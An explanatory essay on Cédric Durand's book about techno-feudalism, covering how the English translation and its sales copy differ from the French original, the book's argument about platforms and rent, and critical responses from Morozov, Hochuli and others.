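# Cédric Durand's "How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-feudalism": the English edition and its reception

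## What is the book, and what did the English edition change?

*How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-feudalism* is David Broder's English translation of *Techno-féodalisme*, a book by the French economist Cédric Durand on the digital economy and its effects on capitalism. The original was published in Paris in 2020, and the left-wing publisher Verso released the translation in September 2024. Durand hypothesizes that digital capitalism is turning into techno-feudalism, his name for a system based on dependence, rent and merged economic and political power. Many English-speaking readers first met the word in *Technofeudalism: What Killed Capitalism*, by the Greek economist and former finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, which came out in English before Durand's book, although Durand's French original is older. The journal American Affairs, in *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, called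 the French original the first book-length treatment of the idea and still the most complete.

### Durand and his vocabulary

Durand teaches political economy as a professor in Geneva and belongs to a Paris research centre, the Centre d'économie Paris Nord. He also writes for the French online journal Contretemps and for Sidecar, the blog of the New Left Review, a British Marxist journal.

Durand's earlier book, *Fictitious Capital* (2017), which Broder also translated, was about finance. Publishers Weekly's review explained that Durand used the term to mean claims on wealth that nobody has produced yet. In a 2022 essay, *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov traced how Durand's argument developed from that book to the next. In *Fictitious Capital* Durand granted that finance can help production by advancing money to firms. But he argued that from the 1970s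 on, two other activities crowded this out: financial institutions used their links with the state to steer public money to themselves, and they drew interest, dividends and fees from productive companies. He closed by wondering whether the result was still capitalism. In *Techno-féodalisme* he asked the same question about technology companies instead of banks.

Durand's answer uses the economic terms profit and rent. Profit is what a firm earns by producing something and selling it in competition with others. Rent is income from controlling something that others need, whether or not the owner produces anything. The economist Duncan Foley, on whose work Durand draws, illustrates rent with a waterfall. Someone who holds an enforceable title to the waterfall can exclude other people, and so can claim a share of what they earn without doing any work.

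Intangible assets, which have no physical form, include software, data, patents and brands. They can yield much more rent than the waterfall because water is scarce, while the owner of a popular song's copyright can collect on it almost without limit.

A mode of production, finally, is the Marxist term for the way a society organises work and decides who takes the surplus, which is what remains after keeping the producers alive and replacing the tools. Feudal lords took it through their legal and political power over peasants and land. Capitalist employers take it by hiring people for wages and selling what they make. Much of the quarrel over Durand's book is about the difference between these terms, since a large company may depend heavily on rent while the mode of production around it is still capitalist.

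Durand calls what the digital companies do "predation", a term he took from the American economist Thorstein Veblen. It means gaining by capturing value made elsewhere instead of by adding to production. The publishers built their descriptions of the book around this term.

### From the French book to the English one

Zones, an imprint of the Paris publisher La Découverte, published the original as *Techno-féodalisme. Critique de l'économie numérique*. A Spanish edition, *Tecnofeudalismo*, followed and kept "crítica" in its subtitle. The economist Cairó-y-Céspedes reviewed it in 2022. Verso's hardback and e-book went on sale in the United States on 3 September 2024, and the hardback went on sale in Britain two weeks later. The paperback followed on 21 October 2025.

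Verso changed the book's subtitle to *The Making of the Digital Economy*, dropping the French edition's word "critique." For a Marxist economist, that word recalls the subtitle of Marx's *Capital*, a critique of political economy, and it signals an examination of how an economy works and of the ideas people use to justify it. "The making of" suggests a history instead. The main title changed more, from the name of a concept to a claim that techno-feudalism has arrived and that Silicon Valley is responsible.

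Inside the covers much less changed. The French edition has an introduction, four chapters, a conclusion and two appendices. Verso's contents list for the hardback has the same parts in the same order, with chapter titles that translate the French ones:

1. "The Poverty of the Californian Ideology", on the belief that digital technology and free enterprise together bring freedom and prosperity
2. "On Digital Domination", on surveillance and dependence
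3. "The Rentier Class of the Intangible World", on intangible assets and the rents they yield
4. "The 'Techno-Feudal' Hypothesis", on feudalism and what might be returning of it

The conclusion also keeps its title, "Fortunes and Misfortunes of Socialisation". Socialisation here means that each person's work depends more and more on the work and knowledge of everyone else. The only new items in the hardback's table of contents are a "Preface to the English-Language Edition", placed before the introduction, and an index.

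The introduction to the English edition, at least, shows no sign of revision, although four years of debate separated it from the French. In a 2022 reply to Morozov in the New Left Review, Durand wrote that discussions with critics since publication had helped him refine the book's theses. But the extract Verso posted in October 2024, titled *From Cyberpunk Dystopia to the Techno-Feudalism of Today*, follows the French almost sentence by sentence. Both versions open in Austin, Texas, in March 1990, when Secret Service agents raided a small publisher of role-playing games and took the manuscript of a rulebook called *Cyberpunk*. Its author, Loyd Blankenship, had used "techno-feudalism" in it for a world in which giant companies offer workers protection in return for loyalty. The real-world evidence that Durand then presents has not been updated since the 2020 edition. For instance, he reports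 that the effective tax rate of multinationals fell from over 35 per cent in the 1990s to under 25 per cent in the second half of the 2010s, and he adds no later figure.

Two sentences did change meaning in translation, probably by accident. In French, Durand warns that a playful fantasy cannot give anyone the keys to the contemporary world. In the English extract, the fantasy "might be able to" do so, which reverses his point, so the "And yet" that follows no longer makes sense. A few paragraphs later, he sets out the question behind the whole book, which in French is what capitalism and digital technology do to each other. In English, it is what they "have to do with each other", which is vaguer and duller.

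A more substantial addition seems to have come after the hardback. The online library Perlego has an e-book of Durand and Broder's *How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-feudalism* whose contents list includes an "Epilogue: A Fragile Leviathan" between the conclusion and the appendices. The epilogue is not in the French edition or the hardback's contents list. Its title is close to that of *Fragile Leviathan?*, an article Durand wrote for New Left Review's Sidecar in late January 2025, the week after the heads of Meta, Amazon, Google and Tesla sat in the front row at Donald Trump's inauguration. Contretemps ran the article as *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille*, roughly "a tinpot Leviathan", and its editors introduced it as an analysis of a new stage in the rise of techno-feudal lords. Perlego's listing also carries the paperback's description, so the epilogue most likely dates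 from 2025 and grew out of the article, although the similar titles are the only direct evidence of a link. The paperback has 256 pages to the hardback's 240, but its pages are smaller, so the difference doesn't show whether text was added.

### How the publishers described it

Changes in the sales copy are easier to follow. Booksellers took advance orders using an early description that posed techno-feudalism as a question. The hardback's description, as shown in the University of Geneva's record of Durand's book (2024), turned the question into a statement. Verso's page for Durand's paperback (2025) makes the claim more strongly.

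| Description | On techno-feudalism | On capital and production |
|---|---|---|
| Durand, French edition, 2020 | A "grande régression" gives feudalism new relevance | Capital "délaissent" (neglects, abandons) production for predation |
| Durand, early English copy | "Have we already entered the age of techno-feudalism?" | Capital "is moving away from production" |
| Durand, hardback, 2024 | "we have regressed into the age of techno-feudalism" | Capital "is moving away from production" |
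| Durand, paperback, 2025 | "we have regressed into the age of techno-feudalism" | Capital "has abandoned production" |

The claim became stronger twice in Verso's English copy. The French copy from Zones was already strong, since "délaisser" can mean to abandon and the publisher was announcing a great regression in 2020. Verso therefore began with a milder claim than the original and worked back toward it. The tense is new in 2025. "Has abandoned" describes a finished change, while the French verb describes one under way. So does the English on Cairn.info's page for a 2025 talk by Durand, where capital "is shifting" from production to predation. Shortening may explain part of the change. The hardback copy also mentioned the return of monopolies, the dominance of a few platforms and the blurred line between economic and political power. The paperback copy keeps the main claim but drops nearly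 all of these details.

The English versions are all less cautious than Durand's introduction. After listing the ways the present resembles Blankenship's game, he writes that they "do not prove anything" and are "mere pointers" in support of a hunch. He calls his fourth chapter a hypothesis in both languages, and the hardback's contents list puts "Techno-Feudal" in quotation marks. The claim on the back cover is stronger than the one Durand makes in his introduction.

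According to Verso's hardback description, networks of information and data are driving economic life "in the direction of the feudal logic of rent, dispossession, and personal domination". The French blurb contains nothing similar. In 2022, however, Morozov used almost exactly these words to summarize an assumption that he attributed to theorists of techno-feudalism and then argued against. Whoever wrote Verso's copy seems to have taken the wording from his summary and used it to promote the book.

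### The endorsements, and how far AI came into it

Verso's endorsements also include Morozov, who is quoted as calling the book "the most sustained attempt so far" at a serious treatment of the economics involved. The quotation comes from his essay on the French edition. He meant it as a compliment, because most earlier writers on the left had treated the new feudalism as a social and political matter and said little about its economics. But the same essay rejects Durand's thesis, which the cover doesn't mention. Morozov holds that Google is a regular capitalist firm engaged in production, and he counts techno-feudalism among the "analytical swamps" that Marxists should avoid.

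The endorsement from the French economist Michel Aglietta is a clearer case, because it concerns another book. Aglietta praises Durand's insight into "finance-driven capitalism over the last three decades" and credits him with tying shareholder value to the globalisation of production. Verso had already printed the same words as praise for *Fictitious Capital*, whose subject they fit. Aglietta does not mention platforms, data or feudalism in them, so they should not count as support for the later thesis. Varoufakis's endorsement is recent and does concern this book, but he describes Durand as treating Big Tech, the largest digital companies, as "monopoly capitalists", which is different from treating them as feudal lords.

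Only one endorser connects the book with the AI boom. Cecilia Rikap, who wrote *Capitalism, Power and Innovation*, says that "in the wake of the AI fever" reading it has become even more indispensable. Malcolm Harris, quoted from New York Magazine, mentions a sentient computer that rules a whole society, but he is describing the plot of *Alphaville*, a 1965 Jean-Luc Godard film that Durand refers to.

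Verso's own descriptions mention algorithms, data, platforms and monopolies, but never artificial intelligence. The French blurb used much the same terms in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paperback's trade search terms, as shown in Agenda Bookshop's listing (2025), include "algorithm", "platform", "monopoly", "stagnation" and "social credit system", along with Amazon, Google, Tencent and Elon Musk. None refers to AI or OpenAI, although a publisher could easily have added both by October 2025. So Verso sold the edition as a book about platforms and monopoly power, and the link to AI came from Rikap.

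Polity Press announced Durand's sequel, *Beyond Technofeudalism*, for October 2026. It is a short book on how to put digital technology to work for an ecological form of socialism. In its description, Polity also states as fact, rather than as a question or hypothesis, that the tech giants "have become modern-day feudal lords". It attributes their power to personal data, "the most valuable commodity in the digital age", and again does not mention AI.

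## What does the book argue?

Durand took both a word and a picture of society from Blankenship's rulebook, *GURPS Cyberpunk* (GURPS stands for Generic Universal RolePlaying System). In the game's imagined world, nobody regulates companies, so they band together into near-monopolies, limit consumers' choices and take over or crush competitors that defy them. Durand emphasizes that people in this world depend on companies, whether as workers, customers or creditors, and that the companies' managers hold both economic and political power over them.

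Durand treats the game's parallels with the present only as a lead to investigate. In the first three chapters he collects evidence about the digital economy, and in the fourth he asks whether it amounts to a new mode of production.

### Chapter 1: five paradoxes

The writers Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron coined the phrase "Californian ideology" in the 1990s. Durand argues that by about 2000 this ideology had become a policy doctrine, the "Silicon Valley consensus". It held that governments should encourage innovation by making markets more flexible, taxing capital lightly and protecting intellectual property strictly. He compares five promises of this doctrine with what followed.

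Durand argues that the promised economy of young, agile firms ended in monopoly. Venture capitalists accept the failure of most start-ups only because a few may become enormous, so a successful start-up either grows into a large company or sells itself to one, as YouTube did to Google and WhatsApp to Facebook. Durand cites an International Monetary Fund study that found companies' profit margins rose 39 per cent between 1980 and 2016, mostly after 2000. He attributes the growth of monopoly to the socialisation of production, which makes firms and their networks bigger as it advances. New technology interrupts this process for a while by breaking up old industries. He thinks the start-up boom of the 1990s was one such interruption, which its admirers mistook for a permanent change.

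The second promise was autonomy at work, but most employees got closer supervision. In Amazon's warehouses, a digital voice in a headset tells workers what to pick, and the numbers they read back produce data used to set their bonuses. Call centres used to review 1 or 2 per cent of calls, but Sayint sells software that analyses every one, including the speakers' tone. Durand argues that employers choose tools that keep workers subordinate, and he doesn't think the technology itself requires this. In his view, employers sometimes give up more democratic arrangements that were productive, as Volvo did when it closed its Uddevalla plant in the early 1990s.

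Openness helped Silicon Valley overtake its rival district in Massachusetts, because engineers could move freely between firms. It was also supposed to spread opportunity, but the rewards were concentrated in a few places because people who work with ideas gain by living near one another. Even in Silicon Valley, nearly a third of residents could not cover their basic needs. Other regions cannot all copy Silicon Valley, because it relies on other places to assemble the goods, grow the food and take the waste.

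The fourth paradox is that digital inventions multiplied while growth in output and productivity slowed. The economist Philippe Aghion blames this mostly on measurement, since statisticians are slow to count the benefits of new products. Durand accepts that many benefits are missing from the figures. Wikipedia, for example, lowered market output by replacing encyclopedias that people paid for. But he denies that better statistics would make the slowdown disappear, and he sees it as a sign of weakness that so much of what is useful in digital technology earns no money.

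Finally, the state did not become obsolete, as had been predicted. The American military bought most of the first semiconductors in the 1960s, and China built its digital industry with public orders, forced transfers of technology and political control of the web. The European Union believed the free-market story and left the choice of technologies to companies. When Durand was writing, only two pornographic sites among the world's fifty most popular websites were European, excluding local versions of Google.

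These findings count against the Californian ideology, but they are not evidence of feudalism. Marx described both the growth of large firms and the employer's control over the pace of work as normal features of capitalism, and Durand uses Marx to explain them. Durand brings in feudalism only at the end of the chapter, through the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote in 1962 of a "refeudalisation of the public sphere", in which politicians display themselves to an audience as lords once did at court, and governments address citizens as consumers. Habermas's claim is about public debate, so the economic claim needs a separate argument.

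### Chapter 2: how platforms hold their users

The second chapter is about dependence. Every search, voice command or rating leaves a trace. A platform pools the traces of millions of people and uses the patterns it finds to improve its service, which attracts more users, who leave more traces. Google Maps can suggest the fastest route because other people's phones report where they are.

Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", treats tech companies' collection of personal data mainly as an intrusion on free individuals. Durand thinks this overlooks what the companies take from users as a group, since the useful part of the data exists only in the aggregate. A private company then returns it to each user in a form that suits the company's own aims. Users can do more than before, but they have less say in how they do it.

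Leaving is difficult, a problem economists call lock-in. Durand gives the simple example of Microsoft Word in *Technoféodalisme. Un extrait du livre de Cédric Durand* (2020), a chapter excerpt published by Contretemps. He uses Word because his publishers, colleagues and students use it, along with more than 1.2 billion other people. Good free alternatives exist, but users can't easily all switch on the same day, and anyone who switches alone has trouble exchanging files.

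Platforms are harder to leave than Word because they also hold users' contacts, search history, habits and passwords. Companies make leaving harder still by making their services work badly with competitors' services. They also draw in other businesses. Google, for example, lets outside developers build on its maps and in return gets data on what the developers' users do. Durand concludes that platforms "are becoming fiefs" and that their users belong to a "digital glebe". The glebe was the land of a lord's estate, which a serf could not leave.

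Uber's drivers are a harder case for Durand, since they own their cars and choose their hours. Researchers, one of whom worked for Uber, estimated that this flexibility was worth 40 per cent of the drivers' earnings. Durand grants that it matters to them. But passengers use Uber for its ratings, instant matching and record of past trips, which no driver can supply alone. Drivers may have no boss, and may even be free to switch platforms, but they still need some platform to do the work at the same standard. Durand argues that this need allows the company to profit from their work.

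Durand ends the chapter with China's social credit system, a collection of public and private databases that reward or punish people and firms for their conduct. In 2018 it stopped 17.46 million people from buying plane tickets. Companies and government share the work. About 80 per cent of the data that Alibaba used to rate people's credit came from outside the company, mostly from government databases. The system is his clearest example of merged economic and political power, but the state is plainly in charge of it, whereas companies stand above governments in Blankenship's game. China's central bank in practice controls the consortium that joins the eight main private rating systems.

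Dependence alone may not distinguish techno-feudalism from capitalism. Microsoft is an ordinary capitalist company that profits from lock-in by selling licences. Lock-in can also end. In *Scouting capital's frontiers*, his reply to Morozov, Durand (2022) acknowledges that MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, before Facebook displaced it. The Uber case is stronger because drivers depend on the platform for their living, but factory workers also need access to someone else's property to earn a living.

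### Chapter 3: four kinds of rent

Durand then looks beyond Silicon Valley at how companies make money from intangible assets. In global supply chains, the firms that design and market a product usually capture more of its value than those that make it. He attributes this to four kinds of rent, three of which he had worked out with the economist William Milberg.

The most familiar kind of rent comes from intellectual property. The owner of a patent, copyright or trademark can stop others from using it and charge for permission. Some firms, known as patent trolls, buy patents only to collect the fees. The hope of such income may have encouraged investment in the 1990s, but Durand, following the Italian economist Ugo Pagano, thinks intellectual property rights now mostly block investment.

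Natural monopoly is a second source. A railway is the textbook case. It becomes more useful as it connects more places, much of its cost is fixed, and nobody can recover the money spent on laying track, so one company can serve the market more cheaply than several. Durand applies this to whole supply chains. Apple gave up its own factories but controls nearly every stage from design to retail. Its suppliers benefit from belonging to such a well-run chain, and they come to depend on Apple.

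That company also collects the data that everyone else in the chain produces and can use it to develop new products and methods. Durand calls the resulting income a dynamic innovation rent. Each of Walmart's more than 17,500 suppliers can see how its own goods are selling, but Walmart can see the sales of all the suppliers' goods, along with their production plans and the purchases of 245 million customers.

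The fourth kind is the differential rent on intangibles. Once software or a design exists, a company can copy it almost for free, whereas every extra phone or shirt takes more material, energy and labour. As output grows, average costs therefore fall much faster for the firm that owns the design than for the manufacturer.

In an invented example, a designer spends 1 million developing a product and then receives 40 for each unit sold, at no further cost. A manufacturer earns 5 per unit after paying all its costs.

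| Invented figures | 30,000 units | 300,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's income | 1,200,000 | 12,000,000 |
| Designer's fixed costs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Designer's profit | 200,000 | 11,000,000 |
| Manufacturer's profit | 150,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Designer's share of joint profit | 57% | 88% |

When sales grow tenfold, the manufacturer's profit also grows tenfold, but the designer's grows 55-fold, even though neither has changed its terms. The designer risks a loss if sales fall below 25,000 units. Its share also stays below 89 per cent, because the manufacturer always gets 5 of every 45.

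The example works only if the designer can keep charging 40. At 300,000 units its costs are about 3.33 per unit, so a rival with the same costs and sales could charge 4 and still make money. Something has to keep that rival out, such as a patent, a brand or a network that customers can't easily leave. The differential rent therefore depends on one of the other barriers. Without them, economies of scale would mostly lower prices.

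Durand argues that controlling information has become the most powerful way to capture value. He does not think that information creates the value these companies receive, so other people still have to produce it. *Tecnofeudalismo. Crítica a la economía digital* (Cairó-i-Céspedes, 2022), a review of the Spanish edition, notes that he treats rent as a deduction from the total surplus that employers get from wage labour. If so, the third chapter is about how companies divide that surplus among themselves. It makes a good case that intangible assets shift income towards the firms that control them (though some critics deny that all of this income is rent), but the surplus still comes from capitalist production.

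### Chapter 4: what is feudal about it?

Durand connects rent to feudalism by examining the power of feudal lords, who used the surplus they took for luxury, followers and war. He disputes the 1971 argument by the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas that serfdom was a kind of contract in which peasants exchanged labour for protection and justice. Durand replies that a lord could refuse protection to anyone he chose, and that peasants could not freely choose between lords. A family that fled needed tools, enough food to last until the next harvest and new land to clear, and would probably end up under another lord anyway. He calls these difficulties "exit costs", the same term he uses for leaving a platform, and this is the book's closest link between medieval and digital power. The parallel is limited, though, because in the same discussion he defines predation as appropriation backed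 by violence, and platforms have no armed force.

Durand makes the comparison more precise by using the French medievalist Guy Bois's definition of the feudal economy, which has two features. The first is the dominance of small-scale individual production, in which peasants worked separately with their own tools. The second is "the seigneurial levy ensured by a constraint of political (or extra-economic) origin", meaning that the lord took his share by force or authority, without having to organise the work.

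The first half of the formula does not fit the present. In a passage that American Affairs quotes from the English edition, Durand calls the resemblance to medieval Europe and Japan "remote and incomplete" and gives small-scale production as the main exception. In his reply to Morozov, he goes further and says that production has instead become ever more socialised. He rests the comparison on the second half.

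Durand begins his case for the levy by noting that Google and Facebook give away most of their services. They control access, and through it a growing part of how people and businesses find and deal with one another. He argues that the income from this position is more like a road toll than a payment in a market exchange. Darcillon (2023), in *Digital Serfs*, quotes the chapter, where feudalism refers to the "non-productive" way these companies capture value. Durand expects them to spend their money on gaining more control, which he calls investing in the "forces of predation", whereas an earlier capitalist would have invested in production.

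Bois, however, required both a levy and political force behind it, and the toll meets only the first requirement. Intellectual property is the best candidate for that force, since governments enforce patents and copyrights. But governments also enforce a factory owner's title to the factory, so legal backing alone doesn't distinguish feudal income from capitalist income. Lock-in fits Bois's second requirement even less, because it is an economic pressure, much like the need to find a job.

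Durand's reply to Morozov is more precise about what a change of system would require. Owners in general would have to stop relying on production for their surplus and take it by coercive or political means instead. A retreat from production in one country would not be enough. Dutch financiers turned away from industry at home after the seventeenth century, but their money helped England to industrialise, and feudal lordship did not return to the Dutch countryside. By this standard, an economy could have monopoly, platform dependence and all four rents and still be capitalist. These would be evidence of a different system only if they were crowding out profit from production across the world economy.

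He also proposes a threshold: "When appropriation exceeds capitalist exploitation, the system will have mutated." This is hard to reconcile with his account of rent. If companies take their rent out of a surplus that wage workers produce, total rent can never exceed that surplus. A workable version would compare the share of the surplus that owners receive as rent with the share they keep as profit from their own production. Durand offers figures on investment and profits that lend his argument some support, but he admits that nobody yet has the statistics to test the mechanisms fully. He leaves open whether the economy has already crossed the threshold.

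### The conclusion: socialisation and planning

Durand bases his political hopes on the part of Bois's formula that does not fit. Marx expected capitalism to make production more and more collective, and Durand thinks it has. According to American Affairs, he concludes that the general dependence on the owners of digital technology is a "Pyrrhic victory" for Marxism, because Marx was right about the trend but it has so far crushed people more than freed them. Very large companies already coordinate much of their production by planning. If they can do this for profit, a society could in principle do it for purposes its members choose democratically.

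Durand also wants the "farewell to the market" to come with "a reinvestment in subjectivity", so that planning leaves people room to develop and act for themselves. In his first chapter, he likewise argues that people find work satisfying only if they have some influence over how it is organised. He expects techno-feudalism to be hard to consolidate because people will resist losing this kind of agency.

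Walmart's example supports the claim that large-scale planning is technically possible. It gives less support to the case for democratic planning, because Walmart's managers set the goals and its suppliers have little choice but to follow. The Chinese system in chapter 2 has the same problem, except that a government is in charge. Durand's argument for planning rests on how much people now depend on one another's work. That would be just as true if the system were still capitalism, so the argument does not need the feudal hypothesis.

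## What did English-language reviewers make of it?

Most English-language critics admired Durand's description of the digital economy but rejected the feudal label. Their main arguments predated Verso's edition. In early 2022 the New Left Review published Morozov's *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, and that summer it published Durand's reply. Two reviewers of the translation, Ruth Aylett and Alex Hochuli, broadly take Morozov's side.

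### Morozov's objections

Morozov traces Durand's thesis to the historian Robert Brenner's account of how capitalism began. Brenner argued that feudalism tied land, labour and technology together, so people couldn't easily move them to more productive uses and had little reason to try. Capitalism separated them, and competition then forced owners to invest and cut costs. Durand thinks data is reversing this separation. Data is tied to the users who produce it and the platform that collects it, so it can't easily move to a competitor, and the pressure to invest in production weakens.

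Morozov replies that technology companies would not spend and hire as they do if they were landlords living on rent. Alphabet's research and development budget rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed one in every 153 working Americans. Google, Amazon and Facebook also held relatively fewer intangible assets than other big corporations, and than they had ten to fifteen years earlier, because handling data takes physical networks and data centres.

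Morozov also insists that these companies produce something, and he illustrates this by comparing Google with Spotify. Spotify sells personalised access to an almost endless collection of music. It spent $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018, and in 2020 it lost $810 million. Its data on listeners helps it keep them, but music is its most important input, and the record labels are the rentiers. Google's product is instant access to a large part of human knowledge. It gives this away and sells advertisers access to the audience, as Spotify does with its non-paying listeners, but it pays almost nothing for its main input, the web pages it indexes. Morozov thinks this explains Alphabet's $41 billion profit in 2020 better than personal data does. He grants that Google may earn rent on its data. But it doesn't own the pages it indexes, and he argues that any investor as rich as Japan's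 SoftBank could pay for a rival index.

Durand's supporters could answer that such companies take in far more surplus than their own employees produce. Morozov replies that Marx expected this of capitalist firms. An automated car wash has no staff and so, in Marx's theory, creates no surplus value. Its owner still receives a share of the surplus that workers produce elsewhere, and Marx called that share profit.

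All this depends on what counts as capitalism. Brenner defined it narrowly, by competition and wage labour. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein also included the wealth that rich countries take from poor ones by force and unequal trade. Morozov prefers the wider definition. If capitalists have always used coercion and political favours, their doing so now is not evidence of a new system. The political theorist Jodi Dean objects that Morozov can then no longer tell capitalism from feudalism. Hochuli, in American Affairs, calls this objection fanciful, since wage labour, dependence on markets and the pressure to compete would still separate the two. Hochuli's answer works, but it relies on most of Brenner's definition.

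### Durand's reply

Durand concedes that the technology companies owe their position to sustained investment. He argues, though, that they invest to build up data, knowledge and infrastructure on a scale that smaller firms can't match, and that this gives them control over how other people deal with one another. This is a reasonable reply to Morozov's point about a rival index, because money alone would not buy the users whose searches improve Google's results. But it also makes the thesis harder to test, because if low investment is a sign that capital is abandoning production, and high investment is a sign that it is funding predation, no level of investment can count against the thesis.

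Durand also denies that people who search on Google are consuming a commodity. In his view, they get access to a free service and in return become part of the company's system. When they search for information, they also give Google information that it uses. Similarly, a supplier's stock levels go into Walmart's computers, and the orders it receives come out of them. Durand thinks this exchange is new, and that the French philosopher Étienne Balibar missed it when he argued that markets are turning every part of life into something for sale. Durand calls the result regressive socialisation, because the socialisation that the left had hoped would free people has instead given a few companies more control over them.

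Durand's other main argument is about stagnation. Morozov had said it was not certain that redistribution to the rich would win out over production. Durand finds this surprising and points to a fall in fixed investment as a share of output in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1972 and 2020. Over roughly the same period, the richest 1 per cent's share of income rose from 10.8 to 19.4 per cent in North America and from 8.4 to 11.8 per cent in Western Europe. In the United States, profits at the 90th percentile of companies were 2.1 times the median in the 1970s and more than six times by 2017. He admits that this gap disappears once financial and intangible assets are included, but he thinks the cash and intangibles suggest that leading firms grow by buying other firms. In *Where is digital technology taking us?*, a later answer to Morozov, he again complains that looking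 only at technology companies hides their effect on the wider economy.

These figures do not show a worldwide retreat from production, which is Durand's own standard. The OECD does not include China, where much of the world's manufacturing went in those decades. Durand himself had warned against this kind of evidence in *Fictitious Capital*, where, as Morozov recounts, he attributed part of the gap between profits and investment in rich countries to their companies investing in poorer ones. Durand also cites a fall in labour's share of income, which he describes as a rise in the rate of exploitation. That is bad for workers, but it means that employers are getting more out of wage labour, as capitalists would want to.

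Morozov's last worry was that attacks on techno-feudalism would make ordinary capitalism look good. Durand answers with a version of Pascal's wager. If the hypothesis is right, critics gain a way to understand new forms of domination, and if it is wrong, the older Marxist critique still holds and they have lost nothing. This answer leaves out what critics could lose by aiming at the wrong target. Hochuli gives the example of the technology critic Cory Doctorow, who wants to make platforms work with their competitors and to let farmers repair their own John Deere tractors. Such measures might help users a great deal, but by restoring competition and private ownership.

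### Reviews of the English edition

In *Digital domination*, a review for the British socialist newspaper the Morning Star, Ruth Aylett calls the book's title misleading because most of the book is about the world economy over the past fifty years and digital technology's part in it. She finds this history "less speculative and more interesting" than the question of feudalism. She compares algorithms that manage workers to the machines that set the pace in factories under earlier capitalism, and cites Lenin's *Imperialism* to argue that a highly monopolised economy can still be capitalist. For Aylett, the key conclusion is that a society could use the same technology to plan its economy democratically, and that what matters is who owns the technology.

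Aylett is right about the balance of the book, since three of its four chapters don't depend on the feudal hypothesis. But she understates Durand's argument in the fourth when she describes it as a neutral overview of the debate over whether capitalism has ended. He argues for his own hypothesis in that chapter, which he wrote two years before the exchange with Morozov.

Hochuli's essay, published in the fall of 2025, is much longer and covers Durand, Varoufakis and Dean. He calls Durand's book the most systematic of the three and "the only text really worth engaging with". He likes that it starts from Silicon Valley's own promises, which he thinks keeps Durand from seeing feudalism everywhere. But he rejects the thesis, and most of his objections concern the meaning of rent.

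He argues that nobody can produce land and that owning it does not by itself give a landlord the means to make money from it, whereas a platform company builds its product and runs a business with it. If the company earns more than other firms because they can't compete, the extra is what Marxists call superprofit, and it is part of capitalism. This is partly a dispute about words. Superprofits from a new invention normally shrink as competitors copy it, and Durand claims that patents, data and networks now keep competitors out for much longer. Calling the extra superprofit rather than rent does not refute that claim. But it is a problem for Durand's threshold for a change of system, which depends on separating rent from profit. Google may earn both from the same advertisement, and Durand offers no way to divide them.

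Hochuli also doubts that anyone today resembles a peasant tied to a lord's land. Durand himself describes Silicon Valley engineers as owing their employers no loyalty and getting no security in return. The objection is fair for engineers, but Durand's "digital glebe" is about users and the businesses that need platforms. Hochuli's better argument against that comparison is that a peasant who left the manor might still live off common land with a hoe or a bow, whereas a driver who leaves Uber has to find another way to earn money, like any worker under capitalism.

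Hochuli also objects that political power is becoming more concentrated, whereas Durand writes that medieval lordships overlapped and sovereignty was fragmented. Modern governments can watch and influence their populations far more closely than before, and Hochuli thinks a close alliance between the state and large companies looks nothing like overlapping lordships. Morozov had likewise complained in 2022 that Durand says little about the American state's part in the rise of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Durand does discuss the state. One of the book's five paradoxes is that the state survived, and his 2022 reply includes political help, such as guaranteed monopolies, in the definition of techno-feudalism. But in that reply he doesn't address Morozov's point about the American state or explain how strong states fit the feudal comparison.

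Hochuli also draws on the work of historians. For decades medievalists have avoided the word "feudalism", because research found too much variety behind it. Susan Reynolds, in *Fiefs and Vassals*, questioned the familiar pyramid of kings, lords and vassals and stressed ties between people of the same rank. Hochuli concludes that a writer who calls the present feudal must either show that it resembles the Middle Ages in many respects, which is hardly possible, or rely entirely on one or two features, which then have to fit perfectly. Durand does the latter, relying on the lord's levy in Bois's definition. Reynolds's findings therefore do only limited damage to his case, but he has to show that platforms collect their income by something like a lord's compulsion.

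Hochuli's own explanation is that conditions long familiar in poorer countries, including informal work, open violence and businesses that live off the state, are spreading to rich ones. He points out that company towns once paid workers in tokens, and that migrants today pay recruiters thousands of dollars for jobs in the Gulf. On this view, the changes Durand describes are real, but they seem feudal only to people who take the rich countries of the twentieth century as the model of capitalism.

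### Durand, Varoufakis and Dean

In spring 2025 the socialist journal Catalyst published *Technofeudalism Is Just Capitalism*, which opens by summarising what it presents as a single story told by Durand and Varoufakis. In this story, companies that own "the cloud" exploit two classes, the "cloud proles" who work under algorithms and the "cloud serfs" who supply free labour as users. Central banks made this possible by flooding the economy with cheap money after the financial crisis. The essay attributes a quotation about serfs to Varoufakis alone and the rest of the story to both men.

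Much of this comes from Varoufakis, including the cloud vocabulary and the claim that central-bank money created the new ruling class. Durand does argue that platforms collect rent from users and other businesses. But according to American Affairs, he traces techno-feudalism to the defeat of the Soviet bloc and the free movement of capital. He discussed the effects of the 2008 bailouts in *Fictitious Capital*, where he identified banks as the beneficiaries. Disproving the claim about central-bank money would therefore not refute the argument of *Techno-féodalisme*.

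Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025), published more than a year after the translation, mistakenly lists Durand's book as *Technofeudalism*, the title of Varoufakis's book. Dean's *Capital's Grave* (2025) adds a third version of the idea, which she calls neofeudalism.

| | Durand | Varoufakis | Dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it began | After the Soviet collapse, with globalisation | With central-bank money after 2008 and 2020 | Over forty years of neoliberalism |
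| Where the power comes from | Intangible assets and control of information | Machines that change people's behaviour | Expropriation and the break-up of public authority |
| Is capitalism over? | Perhaps; the evidence is incomplete | Yes | Capital is turning into something feudal |
| Political hope | Democratic planning | An alliance of workers, users and some capitalists | Struggles led by care and service workers |

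Varoufakis noticed the difference himself. In his endorsement, which Verso prints on its page for Durand's paperback, "monopoly capitalists" run platforms that work like electricity or railway companies, except that they also harvest data to increase their power. Durand does compare platforms to utilities in the book, but the endorsement leaves out the book's fourth chapter and its feudal levy.

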